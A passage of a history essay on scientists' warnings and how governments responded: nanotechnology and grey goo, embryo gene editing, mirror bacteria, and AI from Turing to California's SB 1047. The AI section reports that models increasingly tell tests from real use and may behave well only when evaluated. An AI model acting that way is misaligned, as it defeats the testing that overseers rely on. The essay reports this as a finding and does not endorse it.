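In the same exchange, Smalley told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own journey in nanotechnology, which is strong evidence that Drexler redirected at least one distinguished career. Drexler had also given the public and politicians their idea of what the field was for. But he had no laboratory and had never made an assembler or any part of one.

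Smalley had a Nobel Prize, a $33 million research centre at Rice and experience of persuading Congress. In June 1999, while being treated for cancer, he told a House subcommittee that nanotechnology would lead to drugs that killed tumours and spared healthy tissue. Other chemists could also use his discoveries in carbon-60 and carbon nanotubes, which are rolled-up sheets of carbon atoms. By the usual standards of science, he was much more eminent than Drexler. That didn't make him right about assemblers, but he knew more about how chemical reactions go wrong.

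*Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (Granqvist and Laurila, 2011) traces how the field's leadership changed, using interviews, newsletters, journals, news stories and the records of 12 congressional hearings. Futurists around Drexler created the excitement. Scientists then applied the word "nanotechnology" to much of their existing work on very small structures, which helped them win government support, and finally pushed the futurists to the margins. In *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, the physicist Richard Jones (2011) denies that nanotechnology was a new scientific field. If he is right, neither Drexler nor Smalley founded a field, though Drexler originated an idea and Smalley helped to found a funding programme and a branch of carbon chemistry.

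Smalley had a financial interest in the programme, which paid for some of his research. Baum, the editor who introduced his debate with Drexler, wrote that Smalley believed talk of danger threatened public support for nanotechnology, and Drexler quoted him as urging people not to let a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" scare them away from it. But he didn't invent his objections to protect the money. *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, a Los Angeles Times interview from November 1997, already gives fat fingers and sticky fingers as the two main obstacles to assemblers, more than two years before Joy's essay. Hal Finney (2001), who posted extracts from Smalley's article to a mailing list, remarked that it had nothing new for anyone familiar with Smalley's criticisms. Concern for funding better explains why he made the case so publicly and so absolutely after 2000. Drexler had an interest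 too, since he wanted the government to pay for research on assemblers.

### The study Congress dropped

Neither Drexler nor Smalley testified at the two main hearings on the social effects and funding of nanotechnology in the spring of 2003, though people close to both of them did. The House Committee on Science held the hearing *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003) on 9 April. The witnesses were Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute; Vicki Colvin, who ran a centre at Rice that studied how nanomaterials behave in the body and the environment; the inventor Ray Kurzweil; and the political scientist Langdon Winner. The committee wrote in its briefing paper that many experts thought Joy's fears belonged in science fiction, but that his article "did energize a debate". It described the effect of tiny particles on health and the environment as one of the more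 salient concerns.

The Senate Commerce Committee's hearing on 1 May, recorded in *S. 189, 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2006), was mostly about money. Senator George Allen, who chaired it, warned of stiff competition from Japan, Europe, Russia, Korea and China. One witness was James Von Ehr, whose company, Zyvex, hoped to build assemblers.

The House version of the bill ordered a study of whether "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's name for building with assemblers, was feasible, what stood in its way and how long it might take. The final version instead ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly", a very different process in which molecules floating in a liquid bump into one another and stick together wherever they fit, with no machine to place them. Biologists had already assembled working viruses this way in test tubes. *Omission in the 21st Century Nanotechnology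 Research and Development Act* (Rawstern, 2003) quotes a commentator who compared the new study to investigating whether a sharp knife can sharpen a stick.

The change was deliberate. Nathan Tinker of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association, said its leaders had told Senator John McCain's staff that the original study was a problem and that the government should focus on products that could reach the market within about 15 years. The Alliance's newsletter then celebrated the result, while its president, Mark Modzelewski, mocked people who believed that a "devious cabal" had removed the study. The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society that sympathised with Drexler, observed that members of Congress had voted for the money because they believed in his version of nanotechnology; one congressman had looked forward to "an age of self-replication".

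There is no sign that Smalley asked for the change. The industry had its own reasons for wanting it and might have succeeded without him. But lobbyists could more easily dismiss Drexler's ideas as science fiction after a Nobel laureate had declared them impossible. Smalley was in the Oval Office when President George W. Bush signed the Act on 3 December 2003, two days after the magazine published his exchange with Drexler.

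The law gave surprising weight to other speculative risks. It ordered a second study, on responsible development, which was to consider self-replicating machines and their release into the environment. It also required the programme to fund research on ethical, legal and environmental concerns and to combine this with laboratory work as far as possible. The programme also had to consider the use of nanotechnology in developing AI that exceeds human capacity. Fisher and Mahajan thought this could mark a radical shift in policy, because it let social concerns influence research while the research was under way. The law also required agencies to get products to market quickly, and it included no rule for what should happen if the two aims conflicted.

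Joy can take some credit for these provisions, since the committee's paper cited him. But he had asked for a halt to research, and Congress instead authorised about $3.7 billion for it over four years. The Act matched Winner's proposal for panels of ordinary citizens more closely, naming citizens' panels as one way to consult the public. Philip Bond, an official at the Commerce Department, said the government should identify ethical questions early "as a business proposition".

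### Two academies look at the question

In Britain, the Prince of Wales expressed concern about nanotechnology in 2003, and newspapers reported it as a fear of grey goo. The government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. Their report, published in July 2004, dealt with grey goo in a short annex. They found no evidence that anyone could build self-copying machines in the foreseeable future, or that mainstream scientists were trying to.

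The academies were much more concerned about ordinary particles. Dividing a gram of material into grains a thousand times narrower makes its total surface area a thousand times larger. Reactions happen at surfaces, so a substance that is harmless as a coarse powder may be harmful as a fine one, and very small particles may also get into cells that larger ones can't enter. The academies recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals, that companies have them independently assessed before using them in products such as cosmetics, and that everyone avoid releasing them into the environment until more was known. They didn't think a general moratorium was justified.

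Drexler had disowned the runaway scenario a month earlier. In the journal *Nanotechnology*, he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing never required a machine that could survive and copy itself in the wild. A factory could make another factory while still depending on special raw materials and outside instructions, so it could not spread on its own. They argued that building a replicator that lived off its surroundings would be difficult and would have to be deliberate, and they considered new weapons a likelier danger. Drexler told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

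By 2004 Drexler had retreated from warning about accidents to warning about misuse, though he still held that destructive replicators were physically possible. The change came late. *Nanosystems* had described factories without any roaming machines in 1992, so the public had spent twelve years worrying about a design of his that he no longer needed.

The American study, published in 2006 by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, went beyond the self-assembly question that the Act literally required it to address. The council's committee also heard from Drexler and considered his proposals. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates or speed that the manufacturing he proposed might achieve, or which research would lead there. It did not call the idea impossible, and it recommended funding experiments that could connect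 the theoretical models to real systems. A few years later, The New Atlantis reported that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, including those basic experiments.

### Did grey goo hide the ordinary hazard?

While Smalley and Drexler argued about robots, companies were already selling sunscreens containing nanoparticles, and laboratories were making carbon nanotubes, the main subject of Smalley's research. In 2003 and 2004 two teams, one of them at DuPont, reported that nanotubes damaged the lungs of rodents. In 2008 British researchers injected mice with long, stiff nanotubes and found early signs of the kind of harm asbestos causes. The World Health Organization's cancer agency later classified one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans. Many other nanomaterials have given little cause for alarm.

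The history of nanotechnology gives some support to the complaint that a spectacular danger distracts people from a real one, which critics also make about warnings of AI extinction. The field's most famous argument had nothing to do with toxicity, and as late as 2006, American agencies were spending less than 5% of the nanotechnology budget on health and environmental safety.

But the fear of grey goo also drew attention to the particles. Concern about runaway robots helped bring about the British inquiry, which then directed the government towards toxicity, and the House committee that discussed Joy's essay invited Colvin to testify about nanomaterials. Environmental groups were calling nanotechnology the "next asbestos" by 2003. Politicians probably wouldn't have looked into the toxicity of sunscreen ingredients any sooner if nobody had mentioned robots. The low spending on safety probably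 had more to do with pressure on agencies to produce marketable technology.

### Where the three men stand

Congress and the public heard Drexler, Joy and Smalley. Drexler's vision helped to win money for nanotechnology, but the government did not spend it as he wanted. Congress also dropped the independent review he had asked for, though the National Research Council later carried out part of it. Nobody acted on Joy's call to give up certain kinds of research. The programme's managers followed Smalley's view that assemblers weren't worth pursuing, but the trade association, not Smalley, is the best-documented cause of Congress's decision to drop the review.

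Smalley was right that self-copying robots posed no threat to the children he met in 2003. His claim that such robots would never exist remains untested, and his arguments don't prove it. The claim was also broader than Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power, which was limited to the methods of his day. Smalley had once said that scientists who call something impossible are "probably wrong", and Drexler reminded him of it. Freitas, the Royal Society and eventually Drexler gave better reasons for calm: nobody was close to building an assembler, a useful one wouldn't need to live in the wild, and one that did would have trouble spreading quickly without being noticed.

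Joy's forecast has fared worst, since the 20 years he allowed for an assembler ended in 2020 without one. Drexler's forecast of ten to fifty years runs until 2036. Drexler himself withdrew his best-known warning. His remaining claim is that molecular manufacturing is possible and could produce terrible weapons. Neither that claim nor Smalley's denial has been tested.

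## Human genome editing and mirror bacteria: biologists call for restraint again, 2015–2026

By 2015, laboratories all over the world had a cheap tool that could change the DNA of a human embryo. That January, Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, met with the tool's co-inventor, Jennifer Doudna of the University of California, Berkeley, to discuss what to do about it. In December 2024, another group of biologists warned about mirror bacteria, which did not exist and probably would not for at least a decade. Both groups hoped to repeat the restraint biologists had shown in the 1970s.

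### A tool that any laboratory could order

In 2012 Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier showed how to reprogram CRISPR, a system bacteria use against viruses. A short strand of RNA guides an enzyme, usually Cas9, to a matching stretch of DNA, and the enzyme cuts it there. The cell then repairs the cut, either imprecisely, which often disables the gene, or by copying a template the researcher supplies. CRISPR needs only a new strand of RNA for each target, which is cheap and easy to order, while older editing tools needed a new protein.

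Editing a patient's blood cells affects only that patient, but an edit to a one-cell embryo, a form of germline editing, can end up in every cell of the body, including the eggs or sperm, so later generations can inherit it. Biologists also worried that the editing enzyme might cut in the wrong places, and that an embryo might start dividing before the edit was complete. The child would then have a mix of edited and unedited cells, which testing a few cells from the embryo might not reveal.

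In March 2015 Baltimore, Berg and colleagues (2015), including Doudna and the Harvard geneticist George Church, called for restraint in *A prudent path forward for genomic engineering and germline gene modification*. Many of the countries best able to modify the human germline already banned or tightly regulated it, so the 18 authors asked scientists everywhere else to refrain voluntarily from clinical use, as BioCentury's *Researchers call for gene editing caution* explains. They still wanted laboratory research on whether the method was safe. A month later a Chinese team reported editing human embryos that could not have developed into babies. Only a few carried the intended repair, and the enzyme had also cut the DNA in many wrong places.

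UNESCO's bioethics committee objected on broader grounds that October, saying that changing descendants' DNA would endanger the equal dignity of human beings and "renew eugenics" (UN News, 2015). In December the national science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington, chaired by Baltimore. Thrasher, Baltimore and the other organisers said in *On Human Gene Editing* that clinical use would be irresponsible until the safety questions were settled and there was "broad societal consensus" in favour, but they didn't explain how anyone would know when society had reached one. They also asked for a permanent forum that would include patients, people with disabilities and faith leaders, the kinds of people missing from Asilomar in 1975.

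The same month, Congress added a rider to the federal budget that stopped the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any trial involving a deliberately modified embryo. Congress has kept renewing it. Doudna had testified to a House subcommittee in June 2015, the month the rider first appeared in a draft bill, so the scientists' concern probably helped. But many members of Congress had opposed embryo research for decades and needed little persuading. The rider was also broader than anything Doudna's group had proposed, and blocked a treatment, legal in Britain, that prevents some inherited diseases by replacing an egg's faulty mitochondria.

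### He Jiankui's edited babies

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, went ahead despite the calls to wait. In November 2018, just before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, he announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. A third child from his experiment was born in 2019. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The twins' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm, so the editing exposed the girls to risk for little benefit. The edits did not reproduce the natural variant known to protect people from HIV, and one twin still had a working copy of the gene.

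He Jiankui cited a 2017 report by a committee of the US National Academies in support of his project. The committee had said that trials of heritable genome editing might be permissible for serious diseases, under strict oversight and where no reasonable alternative existed. His project met none of these conditions. Several American scientists had known or suspected what he was doing, and none of them had made it public. Baltimore told the Hong Kong meeting that there had been "a failure of self-regulation".

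In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. China had guidelines against what he did but no specific criminal law until one took effect in 2021. The birth of the gene-edited babies explains that law much better than the warnings of 2015 do.

### The founders split over a moratorium

In March 2019 Charpentier, Berg, the geneticist Eric Lander and 15 others called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on clinical germline editing. Under their proposal, no country would allow it for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, explained its reasons and had broad support at home. They wanted governments to make voluntary pledges because a treaty would take too long.

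Four of the twelve organisers of the 2015 summit signed the new call. Doudna and Baltimore were among the eight who didn't. Doudna preferred strict regulation and objected that a moratorium had no definite end and offered no path to responsible use, although the proposal included a time limit and a procedure for what came next. Baltimore thought a moratorium would be too rigid and hard to undo.

The two camps agreed that nobody should edit a baby yet, but differed over what to prepare for. The organisers in Hong Kong had condemned He's experiment but said it was time to define a path towards proper trials. Lander's group thought this treated the decision as already made, when the public had not been asked whether it wanted edited children at all. The US National Institutes of Health backed the moratorium, and the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) asked regulators not to allow further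 clinical work yet, but no government adopted the five-year plan.

By 2026, companies were pushing to edit human embryos. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reports that Origin Genomics, a New York company founded by Cathy Tie, is testing ways to repair disease genes and aims to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. Another company, Preventive, has raised about $30 million, and its founder, Lucas Harrington, trained in Doudna's laboratory. The budget rider lets such companies do laboratory research but not start a trial in the United States. In June 2026, scientists reported editing human embryos at the one-cell stage, and other scientists feared the work could "open the floodgates", according to Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*.

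### Why a reversed bacterium might be dangerous

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one form of most of them. Its proteins consist of left-handed amino acids and its DNA of right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Only a laboratory could produce one, because evolution would have to reverse all of these molecules at once.

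Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, feared roughly this sequence:

1. Mirror bacteria enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut or lungs, as ordinary bacteria regularly do.
2. Immune cells normally detect bacteria with receptors that fit molecules of the usual handedness. The reversed molecules may not fit.
3. To make many kinds of antibody, the body first has to cut up an invader's proteins and display the pieces. Mirror proteins resist cutting.
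4. The bacteria multiply in the tissues and may kill the host. Animals and plants rely on similar defences, so many species could be vulnerable.
5. Outdoors, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria can't infect mirror ones, and many predators may not be able to eat them. They persist, spread and keep infecting new hosts.

Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that the scientists who issued the warning concluded that enough nutrients have no handedness to keep some mirror bacteria growing. Many of them had expected the bacteria to starve because the food around them would have the wrong handedness.

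At Asilomar, Sydney Brenner's idea of using weakened strains had made an agreement possible. Adamala and her colleagues considered weakening mirror bacteria in a similar way but rejected the idea, because evolution or human error could defeat the safeguards, and someone else could remove them fairly easily once a weakened mirror bacterium existed.

### The researchers who gave up the goal

Chemists at Purdue University pointed out the danger of mirror life in 1992, but the prospect was too remote for anyone to follow it up. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. "Everybody thought this was cool," John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute said in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). No immunologists attended.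 The foundation then gave a grant to work towards mirror cells to a group that included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota. The grant was worth $4 million according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), or $3 million according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

As with Berg in 1971, somebody else had to raise the alarm. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had helped invent gene drives, which can spread an engineered gene through a wild population. Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned with catastrophic risks, began paying for Esvelt's biosecurity research in 2019. In February 2022 Esvelt described the problem to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping Relman would find a mistake in the reasoning. Relman also hoped there was one and consulted ecologists and immunologists, but none of them found any.

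The group then asked a growing number of experts to refute the claim that mirror cells threatened human existence. Adamala joined the effort and changed her mind. She told Ornes she was embarrassed that others had noticed the risks before she did. Glass, who builds synthetic cells with ordinary molecules, said he started feeling ill as he realised where twenty years of his work might lead.

The 38 signatories worked in nine countries and included two Nobel laureates, Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter. Church signed, as did Craig Venter, whose institute had made the first cell with a fully synthetic genome in 2010. These people founded much of the synthetic biology that mirror life would depend on, though mirror life has no founders of its own because nobody has created it. Asimov Press names Adamala and the biochemist Michael Kay as signatories who had hoped to help create mirror life but now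 opposed it.

The signatories asked governments not to permit research to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for it. They also wanted to stop anyone from making a complete set of mirror genes or proteins, and suggested monitoring purchases of some ingredients. They wanted most synthetic-cell research to continue, with no new restrictions on individual mirror molecules, which may make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Adamala and Kay therefore gave up an ambition, and Adamala also gave up the purpose of a grant, but the signatories could keep most of their research. Even so, Adamala and Kay's change of mind is better evidence than a warning about other people's experiments.

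### Objections to the warning

Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas doubts that mirror bacteria would compete well in the wild. He told Scientific American that acting now was like banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime 30 years later. The signatories had acknowledged that mirror bacteria might find less food, but argued that freedom from predators could make up for it. Without the organism, neither side can measure which effect would be larger. Ellington's transistor comparison is weaker than his ecological argument, because the signatories had exempted most of the useful research. But he also feared that regulators would go further than the signatories asked.

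The objections about immunity are easier to test. Some sugars on the surface of cells already occur in both mirror-image forms, and the immune system can recognise both. According to National Academies workshop slides, many of the small proteins animals use to kill microbes work by electric charge, which has little to do with handedness. In reply, the American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria* cites people with inherited immune defects, in whom a few gaps in recognition can make normally harmless bacteria deadly. That makes a serious infection plausible, but it doesn't establish that one microbe could kill a large share of plant and animal species.

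David Perrin, a chemist at the University of British Columbia, thought the *Science* article exaggerated the danger and that the 299-page technical report behind it was more reasoned, according to the American Association of Immunologists' news service (AAI, 2025). Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory has made mirror enzymes that copy mirror genes into RNA, considers mirror organisms far beyond present science. He has research to protect, but he also knows as much as anyone about how hard the chemistry is. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (Zhu, 2025), he tried to bridge the two sides. Zhu wants to develop a mirror ribosome, the machine that makes proteins, because it could produce drugs more efficiently. Adamala would stop there because she thinks the remaining steps to a living cell would be fairly straightforward.

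In the 1970s the rules often restricted the experiments that could have settled the argument. With mirror bacteria, researchers can expose immune cells to mirror molecules without making anything that reproduces. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has listed such experiments. Its computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but Ireland reports that the evidence on immunity is less certain.

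### What institutions did in 2025 and 2026

Expert bodies mostly agreed with the warning. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the analysis in 2025 and supported its main findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Participants at that year's Asilomar anniversary meeting signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it was safe. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In February 2026, WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) found few foreseeable benefits beyond satisfying curiosity, and the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* proposed a global forum to define "red lines".

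The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several other funders announced that they would not pay for research leading to a mirror microbe. Britain's public research funder took the smaller step of adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused.

Governments have done less. The British science advice note *Mirror life* (2025) urged policymakers to distinguish mirror molecules from anything that can copy itself, but it was not government policy. The US National Academies held a workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that some of the signatories helped to found, and published the proceedings without adding recommendations of its own. A working group convened by the Carnegie Endowment is preparing proposals for governments. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies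 had not imposed even the simplest moratorium, one on work meant to create mirror life directly.

### Before and after the tool exists

The 2015 warning came when CRISPR was already cheap and widespread. He Jiankui needed a fertility clinic, ordinary laboratory supplies and a few willing colleagues, and no agreement among leading scientists could have kept him from getting them. Making a mirror bacterium, by contrast, would require years of expensive work by skilled teams, so a handful of funders can delay it by refusing to pay. An early warning also reaches researchers before they have built careers and companies on the technology, when it is easier for them to change course.

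Warning early also has drawbacks. There is less evidence, critics can reasonably call the danger speculative, and publicity may interest people who want a weapon. Genome editing and mirror bacteria also differ in demand, not only in timing. Some parents badly want children free of an inherited disease, and companies hope to sell them embryo editing, whereas hardly anyone needs a mirror bacterium. Restraint on mirror bacteria might therefore have come easily in 2024 even if the technology had been closer.

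The moratorium on mirror bacteria also needs stricter compliance than the one on embryo editing. A few people who break a ban on embryo editing may harm a few children and their descendants, but if the signatories are right about mirror bacteria, a single breach could do irreversible harm.

### Heard, acted on, borne out

Scientists, officials and the press heard the warnings about embryo editing within months. The US budget rider moved policy in the direction biologists had called for in 2015. Their warnings probably contributed to it, but Congress had its own reasons. Governments did not act on the 2019 call for a global moratorium. He Jiankui's experiment confirmed the fear that somebody would edit babies before the method was safe. No independent scientists have published an examination of the three children, so it is unknown whether the edits have harmed them.

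The mirror-bacteria warning also reached governments quickly, partly because its authors had briefed the White House, the British government and the United Nations before publishing it. Funders acted on it. The British guidance is a modest official change, but no country is known to have passed a law against creating mirror life. Nobody can yet say whether the warning is correct. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that no group is known to be trying to make such an organism, and experiments on mirror molecules can test only parts of the argument.

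## Artificial intelligence: what its pioneers said and what governments did, 1950–2026

Some of the world's richest companies are competing to build more capable AI, whereas nobody seems to be making mirror bacteria. Founders of the AI field worried about where it might lead before it had a name. Governments did almost nothing about those worries for some seventy years. In 2023, heads of government began quoting AI scientists on the risk of extinction.

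### Warnings without a response

Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of the digital computer in the 1930s, told an audience in Manchester in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people. He said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), explained in *Science* in 1960 how machines could cause harm without any malice. People might give a machine a goal, find that it acted too fast for them to interfere, and realise too late that the goal wasn't quite what they wanted. Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program was one of the first to learn from experience, replied in the same journal that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out people's instructions.

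In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, Turing's wartime colleague, pointed out that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. He wrote that it would be the last invention anyone needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT was disturbed when users confided in a simple program he had written to imitate a psychotherapist. In 1976 he argued that people should never let a computer make certain decisions, such as a judge's, however well it performed.

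No law or official programme can be traced to these warnings. Congress set up a commission on automation in 1964, but it studied the effects on jobs. Officials could have done little about the machines that Turing, Wiener and Good described, because nobody knew how to build them.

### Asilomar again

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute invited AI researchers, executives and philosophers to Asilomar, the conference centre where biologists led by Paul Berg had met in 1975. Bengio and LeCun sat on the same panel. The meeting produced 23 voluntary principles on research, ethics and long-term issues, which thousands of people later signed. California's legislature endorsed the principles in a non-binding resolution in 2018.

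*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) argues that the organisers copied the worst feature of the 1975 conference by letting the people who build a technology decide which questions about it mattered. Many of the principles are also too vague to enforce. For example, one calls for a "healthy" exchange between researchers and policymakers without defining "healthy".

The order of events also differed. Berg's group paused their experiments and wrote the rules during the pause. The AI researchers wrote principles first, and the institute asked for a pause six years later, when companies had far more to lose from one. Blue and Hogan also accuse the AI meeting of helping industry avoid regulation. That charge fits the companies better than the institute, which asked governments in its 2023 letter to impose a pause if the companies wouldn't agree to one.

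### The letters of 2023

The institute published the pause letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. Bengio signed it, as did Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. Hinton, who still worked at Google, did not. More than 50,000 people had signed within two months, but no company paused.

*Why They're Worried*, a paper by two MIT students, examines why early signatories backed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. The students emailed 143 signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Some signatories wanted to give cautious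 companies an excuse to slow down, and others wanted to alert the public or politicians. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference," said the roboticist Alan Winfield. "Regulators will." The sample is small and self-selected, so the proportions are unreliable.

Hinton's departure from Google became public on 1 May. Two days later he told a conference at MIT that he had recently changed his mind about how well AI systems could reason, and that he wasn't sure the problem had a solution. Bengio said he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton but thought it wouldn't help to tell people they were doomed, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune.

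The extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, followed on 30 May. It was 22 words long and asked for no particular policy, which made it easy to sign. Its signatories include Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Congressman Ted Lieu and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three companies that were racing to build the technology. Andrew Barto, who founded reinforcement learning (the training of machines by reward) with Richard Sutton, also signed. Sutton had already refused to sign the pause letter, so these two founders were also divided.

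### What officials said had moved them

Some of the politicians who responded gave their reasons publicly. In April 2023 the European Parliament's lead negotiators on AI and several colleagues replied to the pause letter with their own open letter. They disagreed with its more alarmist statements but accepted its central message that AI needed urgent political attention, and they called for a world summit. António Guterres cited the extinction statement in June. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament in September.

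Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, also quoted it in a speech on 26 October. He then told his listeners not to lose sleep over the risk and said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate".

In April, a month after the pause letter, the British government promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. Bengio joined the taskforce's advisory board. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tests companies' models. That month Sunak hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had broken codes during the war. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Canada's industry minister said afterwards that "everyone acknowledged" a potential existential risk, which goes further than the text the countries signed.

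The founders' influence is harder to find in Washington. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Bruce Reed, the aide who oversaw the order, told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had added to the president's concern. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in 2025.

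### "A concerted effort"

Sutton thought the letters were part of "a concerted effort in a very deliberate way to change the Overton window", the range of opinions that politicians can safely hold. He told Brownell, in *Doom, Inc* (2023), that he had read the main books on the danger and found frightening scenarios but no argument.

Brownell shows that there was a campaign. Open Philanthropy, which also funded Kevin Esvelt's biosecurity research, had given money to both organisations behind the letters and was paying the salaries of technology fellows in the US Senate. The Future of Life Institute helped collect signatures for the extinction statement with an email headed "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei" (Dario Amodei runs Anthropic). Ramón Brena, a retired researcher who had signed the pause letter because he worried about jobs and personal data, felt that "something was off"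 and did not sign again. The institute replied that it had received nothing from Open Philanthropy since 2020. Bengio said he was not affiliated with either organisation.

Most petitions have organisers, as Leo Szilard's did. The funding doesn't show that Hinton or Bengio was insincere or wrong, but it makes the number of signatures less informative, because people who respond to the same invitation, with the same famous names in the subject line, have not reached their opinions independently.

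Hinton's former colleagues at Google raised a second objection. The company had forced out Timnit Gebru in 2020, after she studied the harms of large language models, and soon afterwards forced out Margaret Mitchell, who had led its AI ethics team with her. Mitchell told the Associated Press she was upset that Hinton had not spoken up during his decade of influence at the company. She accused him of "skipping over" discrimination, hate speech and fake pornography "to worry about something farther off". Hinton told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as existentially serious as his own.

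Mitchell's complaint about Hinton's silence seems fair to me, although it has no bearing on whether he is right about extinction. It doesn't apply well to Bengio, who had warned for years about biased data, autonomous weapons and lost jobs. In 2025 Congress acted on one of the harms she listed, making it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made fakes. Victims and their families had campaigned for that law, and the founders of AI played no visible part in it.

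### The report that Bengio chairs

The governments at Bletchley Park asked Bengio to lead a scientific assessment of advanced AI. An interim version of the International AI Safety Report appeared in May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025, with 96 contributing experts and an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. The writers had full control over the content, and the report makes no policy recommendations.

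A founder who signs a letter can state his own opinion, but as chairman of the International AI Safety Report, Yoshua Bengio had to publish a summary milder than his. He thinks that losing control of AI could end in extinction. The report's first edition told governments that experts disagreed about loss of control, with some calling it implausible, some likely, and others unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

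The second edition came out in February 2026. It reported that several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It also reported that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a model that behaves well in testing may not behave well in use. The United States, which had backed the first edition, did not back this one.

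### A California bill with founders on both sides

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut a model down completely.

Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was the bare minimum. They called it light-touch given the size of the risks, because it required no licence and let companies assess their own risks.

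LeCun, Ng and Fei-Fei Li opposed it. Li, a Stanford professor, had created ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures on which Hinton's students proved the power of deep learning in 2012. The three gave different reasons:

- LeCun wrote that the bill rested on an illusion of existential risk, which a handful of think tanks had promoted.
- Ng argued that governments should regulate uses and not the technology itself. An electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and its maker can't guarantee that nobody will build the bomb.
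- Li said that the bill would punish developers for other people's misuse and discourage companies from releasing models openly, which would hurt universities and small firms most.

Wiener had already answered part of Li's objection by limiting the shutdown rule to copies that the developer still controlled. Ng's analogy suits a component that does nothing by itself, but it is weaker for a model that can carry out a long task on its own, because some of the danger then comes from the model itself.

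Several of these founders had interests at stake. LeCun worked for Meta, which opposed the bill, and investors in Li's start-up opposed it too. Hinton had left Google, and Bengio had never taken a job with a large technology company.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and could therefore give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards regardless of whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, a point close to Ng's. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, but agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

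There is good evidence that Newsom and his allies listened to Li. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had cited Li in opposing the bill, and on the day of the veto Newsom named Li as one of three experts who would help him design better rules. But he began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and many of those had lobbied against the bill. He might well have vetoed it without any founder's support.

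Li and her two colleagues led a group that recommended greater openness, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill along those lines, exactly a year after the veto.

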